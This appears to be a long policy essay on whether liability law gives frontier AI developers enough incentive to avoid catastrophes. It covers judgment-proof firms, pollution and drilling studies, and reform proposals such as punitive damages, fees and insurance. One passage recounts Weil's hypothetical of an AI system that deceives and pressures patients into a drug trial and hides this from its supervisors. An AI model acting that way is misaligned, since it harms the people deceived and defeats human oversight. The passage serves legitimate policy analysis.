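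Suppose an accident has a 1% chance of happening and would cause $1 trillion of harm, and a $1 billion shutdown system would limit the harm to $200 billion. The system would reduce expected harm by $8 billion, well above its price. A firm with only $250 billion to lose has an expected loss of $2.5 billion without the system. With it, the firm would expect to pay $2 billion in damages plus $1 billion for the system, or $3 billion in total. The firm therefore turns the system down, even though it could pay for all the harm that would remain.

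The firm buys the system only if

W ≥ H + c/p,

where H is the harm that remains, c is the cost of the measure and p is the chance of an accident. In this case the threshold is $300 billion. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that for precautions of this kind the choice is all or nothing: a firm above the threshold takes ideal care, and a firm below it takes none.

A firm can also spend too much on preventing accidents because it has spent too little on limiting their damage. Suppose it can reduce the 1% chance of an accident in the same way as before, with k at $1 billion. The ideal plan is to spend $1 billion on the shutdown system and $0.7 billion on prevention, which leaves $1 billion of expected harm. The firm with $250 billion skips the shutdown system and spends $0.9 billion on prevention, because an accident would cost it $250 billion instead of $200 billion. Expected harm is then $4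 billion, although the firm would look unusually careful to someone who saw only its prevention budget.

In practice, many measures reduce both the chance of an accident and the harm it does. Monitoring how customers use a model can stop some attacks from starting and cut others short. A firm that expects an accident to bankrupt it will still pay for such monitoring, but only to the extent that it prevents accidents. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also acknowledge that real firms have imperfect control over how much harm an accident does, so the outcome is less extreme than all or nothing. A developer that might cause either a $100 billion accident or a $10 trillion one still has some reason to keep the damage small.

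### Firms close to insolvency

Shavell assumed that precautions take effort but don't reduce the money available for victims. This assumption fits a careful driver better than a company that pays for safety research. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, dropped it and found that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take either too much care or too little.

Suppose a firm has $100 and an accident would cause $100 of harm. The chance of an accident is 60%, and a $15 measure would lower it to 50%. The measure prevents only $10 of expected harm, so it isn't worth $15. But the firm expects to lose $60 without the measure. With it, the firm pays $15 and then has a 50% chance of losing the remaining $85, for an expected total of $57.50. The firm buys the measure because, in the half of cases where an accident still happens, the $15 would have gone to victims anyway.

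Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain that each dollar of precaution effectively costs such a firm only 1 − p(x) dollars. The discount equals the probability of an accident, p(x), so it is tiny when accidents are rare. In the worked example, it would lead the firm with $250 billion to add about $0.3 million to the $0.9 billion it already spends. Trout, following Shavell, concludes that the effect does not help with unlikely catastrophes.

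Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also showed in a second paper, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004), that the discount applies only to measures that make accidents less likely. They add that a poor firm may take even less care than Shavell's model implies, because it can't spend money it doesn't have. Z.ai raised about $560 million in its IPO, which could not have covered $5.1 billion of precautions.

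Economists disagree about which liability rule leads to more care when precautions cost money. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces ideal care over a wider range of assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* instead finds more care under strict liability. Precautions of a few billion dollars would barely reduce the assets of a developer with $250 billion, so the disagreement matters more for small developers than for Anthropic.

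### Do precautions against small accidents prevent large ones?

So far, the developer has faced only the danger of a catastrophe. Real developers also have to worry about fraud, faulty code, bad advice and other harms they can easily pay for. A measure that prevents these may also make a catastrophe less likely. Safeguards that stop a criminal from using a model for fraud might also stop a terrorist, and better security makes theft harder, whatever the thief's motive.

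Suppose the model in the worked example would also cause $20 billion a year of ordinary harm, which the developer could pay for, if the developer took no precautions. Suppose also that the same precautions reduce both risks at the same rate. The firm with $250 billion then faces expected losses of $22.5 billion before precautions, instead of $2.5 billion. It spends $3.1 billion on precautions instead of $0.9 billion, and the remaining risk of catastrophe falls from 64 times the ideal to 8 times.

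The best reason to think that developers will take more care than the simple model implies is probably that much of their incentive can come from the market instead of the courts. In Tsoy's model, only the businesses that use an AI system bear the losses from its errors, but the developer still invests in safety because those businesses will pay more for a safer system. The developer may invest too little, since it doesn't receive the full value of the improvement, and pressure from rivals to release quickly can reduce its spending further.

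Trout finds that market forces of this kind protect a company's customers more than they protect strangers. Customers can pay for a safer product or go elsewhere, but strangers can do neither, and they would make up most of the victims of a pandemic.

The benefit also disappears if the two dangers require different precautions. A filter that stops a model from reproducing copyrighted books doesn't stop it from helping someone design a pathogen, and testing a model for biological risks doesn't keep it from giving bad legal advice.

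If the example's precautions against ordinary harms and against the catastrophe were entirely separate, the firm would spend $3.0 billion on the first and $0.9 billion on the second. That total of $3.9 billion is more than the $3.1 billion it spent when the same measures covered both, but the risk of catastrophe would be back at 64 times the ideal level. A developer's total safety budget is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects people from a catastrophe.

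Precautions against small accidents might hide a larger danger. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that liability could give AI companies a strong incentive to eliminate "warning shots", the smaller accidents that reveal a problem, without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer might train a model to stop one kind of misbehavior that had led to lawsuits but leave the underlying cause in place. Fewer accidents would make the model look safer to its developer, its insurers and the public.

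Weil's proposal for punitive damages after small accidents depends on the same connection. It would allow them only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to reduce the harm a developer could pay for would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Courts would have to decide this case by case, and the accidents most like a catastrophe may be too rare to give them many opportunities.

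## Do firms with capped liability take less care in practice?

In theory, a firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care. Nobody can test this on AI catastrophes, because none has happened, but economists have tested it on toxic waste and oil wells. In both cases, a change in the law suddenly altered how much some firms stood to lose.

### Pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling

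Under the Superfund law of 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make companies pay to clean up land they have polluted. Cleaning up one of the worst sites costs $43 million on average, and some claims run to billions. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from the chemical company Lyondell, which filed for bankruptcy, and recovered only a fraction of it. When the polluter is a subsidiary that can't pay, the EPA may try to collect from its parent company.

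Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the ability to, while others applied a narrower test. The *Bestfoods* ruling that year made parents liable nationwide only if they ran the polluting plant themselves. Parents gained protection in regions where courts had been stricter, and little changed elsewhere.

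In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used this difference as a natural experiment. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. They compared the change in pollution at plants in the stricter regions with the change at plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. This reduced the chance that one company's troubles, or a slump in one industry, would distort the result.

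Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the comparison plants. They also made 15% to 17% fewer production changes that reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no clear change in output or employment, so the plants seem to have polluted more because they took less care. The effect was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, where the parent's protection matters most. Investors apparently valued the protection, since shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the Supreme Court hearing.

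This is good evidence that protection from liability reduces care, but we can't scale the 5% to 9% up to an AI developer without knowing how many dollars of expected liability the ruling removed. The subsidiaries could also still lose their own assets. The study measured routine waste, which a plant can increase a little at a time, rather than rare accidents.

### Texas drillers and the 2001 bond requirement

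A 2001 Texas law, by contrast, required every oil and gas operator to post a bond, which is a promise by an insurer or similar company to pay for environmental damage if the operator doesn't. Insurers charged more to firms with weak finances or a poor safety record, so a firm that had expected to escape its cleanup costs through bankruptcy now had to pay for the risk in advance.

Three-fifths of these 8,235 operators had revenue of about $250,000 a year or less. Each had to comply with the bond requirement when its annual license came up for renewal between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so a firm could not choose a later one to delay compliance. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this timing to separate the effect of the bond from other changes in the industry.

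Many small firms left. The table shows the share of firms that left the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bond takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

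Oil and gas output among the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% once the bond applied. Boomhower found no measurable drop at license renewal in earlier or later years.

Environmental results improved after the requirement. The number of wells that firms leaving the industry abandoned for the state to deal with fell from about 16 a month to about 3. This was partly because fewer firms were leaving, but abandoned wells per lease also fell, from about 0.08 to 0.025. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%.

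The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. The theory predicts this difference, since large drillers could already pay for the damage they caused. A change in the weather or oil prices would probably have affected both groups.

Part of the improvement came about because the small drillers with the worst records left, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. That benefited the environment, but it makes the study weaker evidence of how a given firm behaves when it has more to lose. Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so careful companies would have less scope to replace careless ones.

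Some firms may have left because they could not get bonds at a reasonable price. In 2003, supporters of a bill to change the bonding rules argued that many small producers had this problem, according to the Texas House Research Organization. If they were right, the requirement drove out some careful firms along with careless ones, and the exits overstate how many firms had relied on escaping their debts.

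A bond that once covered most of the damage can become too small as costs rise. IEEFA, an energy research institute, reports that the average cost of plugging an abandoned well in Texas rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026, and that the state's total plugging liability grew by 22% a year over the same period. Only the state legislature can update the bond requirements, according to Oil & Gas Watch.

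### Moving the danger to another company

Firms can respond to liability without becoming safer. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposure to toxic substances, which may cause disease only decades later. A large company has time to hand the hazardous step to a small separate firm. By the time workers fall ill, that firm may have few assets or may no longer exist.

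Ringleb and Wiggins tested whether firms avoid liability by moving hazardous work into small corporations. They analyzed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts were expanding liability. They linked the change in liability rules to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries, and concluded that firms might often be doing this. The evidence is less direct than in the pollution and drilling studies, because a new small firm in a risky industry may be a spin-off designed to avoid lawsuits or just a cheaper supplier.

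Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied firms whose liability risk rose when scientists discovered that a chemical their workers handled caused cancer. These firms, especially the financially weak ones, tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated plenty of cash. This counts against the idea that a firm facing ruin will gamble because it has little left to lose. Managers seem to have wanted to save the company and their own jobs.

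Buying another business doesn't protect workers from the chemical, but it gives victims more assets to collect from. That raises the cap on liability, even if the managers were acting only in their own interest. Firms' share prices typically fell when they announced these purchases, which suggests that shareholders would have preferred to keep less at risk.

An AI developer might leave the most dangerous uses of its technology to small companies that build on its models, or it might grow into a diversified group with far more to lose.

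### Comparing drillers with AI developers

In theory, a firm's incentive to take care depends mainly on the ratio of the harm it could cause to what it could lose, so a Texas driller can be compared with a frontier AI developer despite their difference in size. A driller with $100,000 that causes $1 million of damage can pay for a tenth of it. A developer whose owners have $1.5 trillion at stake would bear about the same share of a $16 trillion catastrophe.

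In the pollution study, the effect of the *Bestfoods* ruling was particularly strong for plants with publicly traded parents, so the problem isn't confined to tiny firms. But the effect came mainly from parents that already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress. Anthropic doesn't fit that description well at present, though a developer running short of money might fit it better.

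The harms from wells and plants differ from an AI catastrophe more than the firms that run them differ from AI developers. Wells need plugging, and plants produce waste every year, so managers could learn from experience what carelessness would cost them. AI developers have no experience of a trillion-dollar accident. A manager who thinks one is impossible will not spend money to prevent it, whether the company could lose $250 billion or $16 trillion, so the cap does not affect how much care that manager takes.

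### Would developers be careful anyway?

Trout examined what might weaken frontier developers' incentives to take care and concluded that inability to pay was not the main problem. Trout found that the large technology companies could easily pay $20 billion, which seemed to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but many startups could not. Trout also doubted that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

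The conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, which Anthropic could now pay for 12 times over, but it doesn't follow for a catastrophe 800 times larger. Trout's broader point still matters, because firms have several other reasons to be careful that the simplest model of a judgment-proof firm leaves out.

The most obvious incentive to take care is that a catastrophe could cost shareholders everything they own in the company. This incentive is strong, but it is capped at the value of their shares. In the earlier example of a $16 trillion catastrophe, a firm with $1.5 trillion to lose (Anthropic's value at its IPO) still took about 11 times the ideal level of risk.

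The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, point out that the owners of a failed firm also lose its future profits. The owners' incentive to take care therefore shouldn't be measured by cash alone. Counting future profits doesn't raise the $1.5 trillion, though, because investors have already included their estimate of those profits in the share price.

A catastrophe might also destroy the developer's value without a single lawsuit. Suppose customers desert a company worth $1.5 trillion and its value falls by $1.2 trillion. Liability can then take at most another $300 billion from shareholders, however many people have died. If the company would lose its entire value anyway, liability adds nothing to the owners' incentive. In general, if V is the company's value and B is the loss of business, the most that liability can add is

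min(D, V − B).

A larger award would make no difference to shareholders who had already lost everything, which is a serious objection to blaming weak liability for a developer's lack of care. But shareholders might still take too little care, since they would bear only $1.5 trillion of a $16 trillion loss.

For smaller disasters, the prospect of losing customers might lead developers to take more care than the harm alone would justify. If a developer caused $200 billion of harm, paid for all of it, and lost another $300 billion because customers left, its owners would lose $500 billion. But a business that finds a model useful may keep paying for it after a terrorist misuses it, much as buyers of oil may not care which driller abandoned a well.

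Regulators could shut down a developer after an accident, but this would add little incentive to take care, because paying damages would already have wiped out most of the shareholder value that a shutdown would destroy. Rules that apply before an accident, or prison for executives who break them, can add more because they don't depend on how much money the company has left.

### Shared reputation and the fear of failure

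A catastrophe caused by one developer could also damage all the others, which gives them a reason to watch each other. But each developer has too little incentive to protect the whole industry. If an accident wiped out $5 trillion of value, split equally across five developers, the one that caused it would lose only $1 trillion. The other four could press that developer to take more care, but they compete with it and can't easily see what it is doing.

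Trout describes how the American nuclear industry eventually got around this problem. After the Three Mile Island accident, plant owners created an institute that inspects every plant and reports on how well it is run. The institute once helped force out a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. The owners had a shared reputation to protect before the accident too, but they built an effective system only afterward. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry group, is still very far from being able to play a similar role.

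Fear of going out of business can also make a firm take more care or less. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a firm takes more care, and may take too much, when an accident is the most likely cause of its failure. When poor profits are the greater danger, it spends less on safety, sometimes less than the simple judgment-proof model predicts. Trout cites studies in which firms with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. Those results fit the model, but a firm may also cut safety spending just because it is short of money.

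In 2025, Trout thought AI startups worried more about falling behind their rivals than about a rare disaster. Anthropic's finances have since improved greatly, so Trout's description better fits OpenAI, which is still spending cash quickly.

Competition rewards safety work that customers notice, such as making a model invent fewer facts. It gives companies less reason to fund research on controlling very capable systems, and that research may help rivals as much as the company that paid for it.

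### Their own lives

If an AI system killed everyone, the people who built it would die too, and bankruptcy can't limit that loss. This gives them an incentive to take care beyond the financial one, and is probably the best reason to doubt that executives would treat extinction as no worse than losing their shares.

The value of employees' own lives is still small compared with the harm to everyone else. Even at ten times the Transportation Department's value per life, the lives of 5,000 employees would be worth $710 billion, less than half of what Anthropic's shareholders have at stake. Employees' motive to protect themselves is also much weaker for a catastrophe that most people survive. If a pandemic killed one million of about 340 million Americans, a typical executive's chance of dying would be about 1 in 340, and wealth might lower it further.

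Executives may also care about other people's lives or their families' future, and those who do might spend far more on safety than any court could demand. But fearing a disaster doesn't necessarily make someone stop building the technology that could cause it. According to Trout, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25% in 2023. The company has kept building more powerful models. Someone who thinks rivals would build the same technology less carefully may sincerely conclude that stopping would leave the danger unchanged or make it worse.

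### A prize worth the risk

Developers also expect large rewards for succeeding. Suppose skipping a safety measure lets a developer release its model sooner and raises its chance of winning $500 billion of business by 10 percentage points. The expected gain is $50 billion. Suppose it also raises the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its owners can lose no more than that, so their expected loss is $15 billion and skipping the measure is profitable for them. The expected harm to society is $160 billion, and society gains little in return if the developer only takes the business from a rival.

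Executives' pay can make such gambles more attractive. Akey and Appel found that the increase in pollution came from companies whose executives' pay rose most with the volatility of the share price. Stock options reward volatility because their value can rise without limit but can't fall below zero. AI companies also pay many of their staff partly in equity, though a founder who already owns billions of dollars in shares has a lot to lose.

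Decision-makers may also misjudge the odds. Trout cites research that people tend to either exaggerate very small risks or treat them as zero, and that startup founders are unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk. Venture capital rewards these traits because one huge success can pay for many failures. Trout adds that in a race to build the most powerful system, the fastest company may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

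General research on founders may not fit the AI industry well, since several of its leaders have publicly warned about extinction. But people can believe that a technology is dangerous and still think their own company will be the exception, much as drivers accept the accident statistics but consider themselves safer than average.

### What developers do now

Trout's evidence on developers' behavior was mostly discouraging. It included press reports that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after release, and the fact that OpenAI had disbanded its team working on how to control future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said safety research should have a higher priority.

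Some evidence from late 2026 is more encouraging. Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would last at least six weeks, that its purpose was to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

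Developers have also let outsiders look more closely at their work. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

In its October review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, as of July 2026. But METR attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Low risk is therefore poor evidence that a developer is taking enough care, because the risk could rise as models improve.

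None of this shows how much liability contributes to the care firms take. Suppose Anthropic's delay cost it $2 billion. Shareholders with $1.5 trillion at stake would accept that if it lowered the chance of losing everything by at least 1 in 750. Someone who counted the full $16 trillion of harm would accept the same delay for a reduction of only 1 in 8,000. An observer who doesn't know how much the company expected the delay to reduce the risk can't tell which calculation it made, or whether it was thinking about money at all.

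Several other things were changing at the same time. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, cyberattacks using AI were increasing, and Congress was considering new rules. Akey and Appel could isolate the effect of liability because the law changed for some plants but not for others. Developers usually offer the same model nationwide, so a new liability law in one state would affect their precautions everywhere, and researchers would have no unaffected group for comparison.

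## How much of the gap could proposed reforms close?

A reform narrows the gap if it makes developers count harm they could never pay for. In the earlier example with three possible accidents, the developer risks $10.1 billion of expected harm a year. If it can pay at most $250 billion, liability would not cover $9.4 billion of that expected harm. If the limit is the $1.5 trillion its shareholders could lose, liability would not cover $7.3 billion. Some reforms would make the developer count only a few million dollars of this uncovered harm. Others could in principle make it count nearly all of it, but only if someone estimates the risk correctly.

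### Strict liability

Strict liability gained a lot of support in the fall of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted on their own. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House had just ordered frontier developers to disclose such incidents immediately and help repair any damage. Until then, the White House had relied on voluntary commitments.

Strict liability wouldn't raise the amount a developer can pay. If victims could prove negligence in one accident out of three, the developer in the example would expect to pay about $240 million a year. Strict liability without exceptions would triple this to $725 million, or 7% of the expected harm, and the developer still wouldn't pay for the other $9.4 billion. The reform would help victims much more in the $10 billion accident, which the developer can afford, because they would collect in full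 every time instead of one time in three.

Weil has proposed other changes, including a broader view of which harms a developer should have foreseen and different rules for valuing lost lives. These would also raise what a developer owes for a catastrophe without raising what victims can collect.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could limit open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. A developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run a hospital's software or a trading system itself. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, since it has no control over the people who download the model.

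### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil's main proposal is to add punitive damages after accidents that a developer can pay for but that could easily have been far worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and hides this from the people and the AI system supervising it. The drug causes 100 patients $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion, or $2 billion of expected harm. Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

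In general, Weil would set each victim's punitive damages at

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the victim's own compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer should have expected to pay for smaller accidents. EP is an elasticity that measures how much precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut the risk of catastrophe by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the accidents the developer can pay for.

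The last fraction directs most of the money to accidents that resemble a catastrophe. Suppose N is $7 billion and a developer expects to pay as much compensation for deception by its systems as for faulty advice. If the elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for faulty advice, the average is 0.6, and the developer would expect to pay $5.8 billion in punitive damages for deception and $1.2 billion for faulty advice.

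In the three-accident example, only the $10 billion accident is small enough to compensate. It has a 1% chance of happening each year, so CT is $100 million, and the victims' compensation is 100 times CT, or $10 billion. If N is $7 billion, their punitive damages are 100 times N, or $700 billion.

Weil's clinical trial example leaves out this multiplication. The $2 billion award makes the developer account for the whole risk only if a near miss and a lawsuit are certain to follow. If the chance of both is only 1 in 100, the developer expects to pay $20 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be $200 billion to make up the difference. Weil has suggested that courts could use the harm a system actually did as CT, since the developer would probably withdraw the system afterward. That harm is easier to measure, but using it produces the smaller award.

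An award of $700 billion is nearly three times Anthropic's cash. After spending all its cash, Anthropic would have to raise about $460 billion, roughly four times what it raised from its IPO and private sale. But the award would follow a fairly small accident, when the business might still be healthy, so a company worth $1.5 trillion could raise the money by selling new shares. This is an advantage over suing after a catastrophe, when much of that value might be gone.

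| Limit on punitive damages | Largest award after the $10 billion accident | Put back into the developer's calculation each year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times compensation | $90 billion | $0.9 billion |
| The rest of the developer's $250 billion | $240 billion | $2.4 billion |
| The rest of its $1.5 trillion market value | $700 billion (all that the formula requires) | $7 billion |

The first row reflects current American law. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. The clinical trial award is 200 times the compensation. In 1993 the court had upheld an award more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done the plaintiff far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it ruled that a jury can't punish a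 defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly everyone at risk from an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

Punitive damages also normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil expects victims could rarely prove. Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement, but they couldn't remove the constitutional limit. The scheme would therefore close more than a small part of the gap only if the Supreme Court allowed larger awards.

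Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also doubts that courts could estimate the risk well. Small accidents may rarely have much in common with a catastrophe, and awards may vary so widely that developers would rather invest in lawyers than in safety. Weil told Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their mistakes average out.

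Juries' mistakes average out only if the developer can pay every award. Suppose the right award is $200 billion, but half of juries award $20 billion and the other half $380 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $250 billion pays only $135 billion on average, because it can't pay the higher award in full. Unpredictable juries would therefore weaken the incentive even if they were unbiased.

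The dollar value of the harm from extinction is also uncertain. In the same interview, Weil gives an example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. The expected harm from that chance alone is $116 billion at the Transportation Department's value per life, but $600 million at Posner's value of $600 trillion for extinction.

The scheme also depends on near misses happening. If a developer prevents half of them without making a catastrophe less likely, CT halves and each award doubles, so the developer gains nothing. This protection ends once the awards exceed what the developer can pay. With N at $7 billion, a developer with $250 billion starts to escape some liability when the chance of a near miss falls below about 3% a year, and one with $1.5 trillion when it falls below about 0.5%. Weil accepts that a developer could take too much risk if it were confident of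 avoiding near misses, but sees no strong reason to expect this.

### Fees paid in advance

Trout proposes charging developers for risk before any harm occurs, as in Shavell's chemical plant example. Every developer training a model above a certain size would have to join a government program and pay a fee for each training run. The government would cover disasters too large for private insurers.

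A fee equal to the $9.4 billion that liability doesn't cover in the example would be about seven weeks of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. If the fee were accurate and fell as the developer became safer, it would close the whole gap. Most of the fee isn't a cost to society, because the government can spend the money. Trout would spend it on safety research, adding to developers' own contributions and favoring projects that many developers support.

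The government would estimate the damage from different disasters and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely each one is. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts predict on average that 10% of them will put a risk above 1 in 1,000, but 25% do, those 25% earn a bonus.

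The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. An expert who believes the risk is high will therefore expect the rest of the group to underestimate how many people share that belief, so answering honestly is the expert's best strategy.

A developer that could save billions of dollars in fees has a strong reason to give a low estimate anyway. Trout suggests making the bonuses much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. Under the second option, developers could still save money by colluding to give low estimates, though each would be tempted to give a high estimate to raise its rivals' fees. Trout would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers, and have independent experts make up most of the group. But these experts would lack much of the private information the survey is supposed to reveal.

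Honest estimates can also be wrong. In the 2023 study that paired skeptics with people worried about AI, the worried group's probability of an existential catastrophe was over 150 times the skeptics'. Both groups may have been honest, yet fees based on their answers would differ by the same factor. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests getting estimates from insurers. The federal government already makes them price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter would have it require the same for severe AI disasters. Insurers price risk for a living, but an insurer that doesn't have to sell cover at its estimate loses nothing if the estimate is wrong.

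The fee must also reward care. Trout criticizes the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for a similar guarantee, because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so owners couldn't lower them by running the plant more safely. Trout's proposal risks the same problem, since it recommends tying the fee to the amount of computing used in training. Two developers that used the same amount would pay the same fee, even if only one of them spent $5 billion on safety. Setting a separate fee for each developer would solve this, but the experts would then have to judge how safe each developer is as well as how dangerous large models are in general.

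### Sharing the bill among developers

The main way to raise what victims can collect, apart from making shareholders or executives pay personally, is to bring in other companies' money. Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe it couldn't pay for, all the others would have to pay the rest. Riskier developers would pay a larger share, under a formula that might include their computing, the size of their models and their AI revenue. Friedman modeled the scheme on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

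Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together have about $700 billion in cash, including the $75 billion SpaceX raised in its IPO. Their combined market value is about $13 trillion. The table shows the three-accident example with different pools.

| Money available | Amount | Share of expected harm that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cash | $0.25 trillion | 93% |
| All six companies' cash | $0.7 trillion | 82% |
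| All six market values, with no fall in share prices | $13 trillion | 15% |
| The same after a 50% fall | $6.5 trillion | 47% |
| The same after an 80% fall | $2.6 trillion | 66% |

The last three rows are upper limits, since victims can't collect a company's full market value, and they depend heavily on share prices. If an AI catastrophe halved all six companies' market values, the pool would lose $6.5 trillion, over nine times their combined cash. The cash is more reliable and would cover a fifth of the $3.5 trillion average loss in the Lloyd's payment-system scenario.

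Pooling also leaves the responsible developer's own loss unchanged. If Anthropic causes $1 trillion of harm and pays its $250 billion, its shareholders lose the same amount whether or not the other five companies pay the next $450 billion. The scheme makes Anthropic more careful only if the other companies press it to be.

In the example, the other five companies would expect to pay about $1.1 billion a year in total for Anthropic's accidents, or an average of $225 million each. That would justify a fair amount of monitoring. But a company that paid for an inspection would receive only about a fifth of the savings, so each would prefer to let the others pay. Friedman suggests that developers could agree on joint safety standards and outside audits, and that Congress could exempt these agreements from antitrust law.

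A developer could become less careful if others had to share the bill before it had spent everything it could. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to have others pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money. But Friedman also considers having them pay earlier in exceptional cases, such as when the developer is close to a major safety breakthrough and its failure might send its staff and technology to a less careful company. The developer's shareholders would then keep some of what they would otherwise have lost, much as in a government rescue.

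Large companies could also limit their contributions by moving their frontier models into a subsidiary with few assets, so a law on shared liability would have to cover parent companies.

### Compulsory insurance and a mutual insurer

Weil's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (July 2026) argues that compulsory insurance would check developers' safety better than private auditors would. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Weil objects that each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as banks once chose the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, so auditors would compete by being lenient. By contrast, an insurer that approves an unsafe developer has to pay claims.

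The insurer's incentive is limited in the same way as the developer's. Trout recommends that the few leading developers carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. In the three-accident example, each accident would use up the whole policy. The $16 trillion accident accounts for 79% of the expected harm but only 4% of the insurer's expected payout, while the $10 billion accident accounts for about 80% of the payout. The insurer would therefore have little reason to look for signs of the worst catastrophe. Weil acknowledges that premiums would not reflect these risks, and proposes that insurers disclose their assessments and that the government supervise the extreme risks directly.

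Insurance payouts would do little to close the gap for a developer with $250 billion. In the example, a $2 billion policy would cover about $5 million of the $9.4 billion in expected damages that would otherwise go unpaid each year. A $20 billion policy, the maximum Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover, would add only $50 million a year to what victims could expect to collect. Payouts would make more difference for a small developer with $500 million, since a $20 billion policy would pay for the whole $10 billion accident.

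Premiums could have a larger effect if they fell when a developer became safer. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that coverage of a few hundred million dollars would cost about 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year, and expects few insurers to offer much more than $500 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A developer that could lower its premium by improving security and monitoring would have a reason to do so even if it gave no thought to a catastrophe. Weil argues that these measures would reduce the extreme risks too, because the worst disasters would involve the same failures of security and containment as smaller ones.

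The punitive damages Weil proposes could encourage developers to buy more insurance. Weil told Filan that the largest policies cover around $10 billion, and that courts could start by treating any larger harm as uninsurable. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy would raise that threshold to $100 billion, and only harms above it would count toward punitive damages.

If insurers refused to offer enough cover, Trout would have the developers form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. In September 2026, Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani proposed one in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and fund joint safety research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements, so experts never find out what went wrong.

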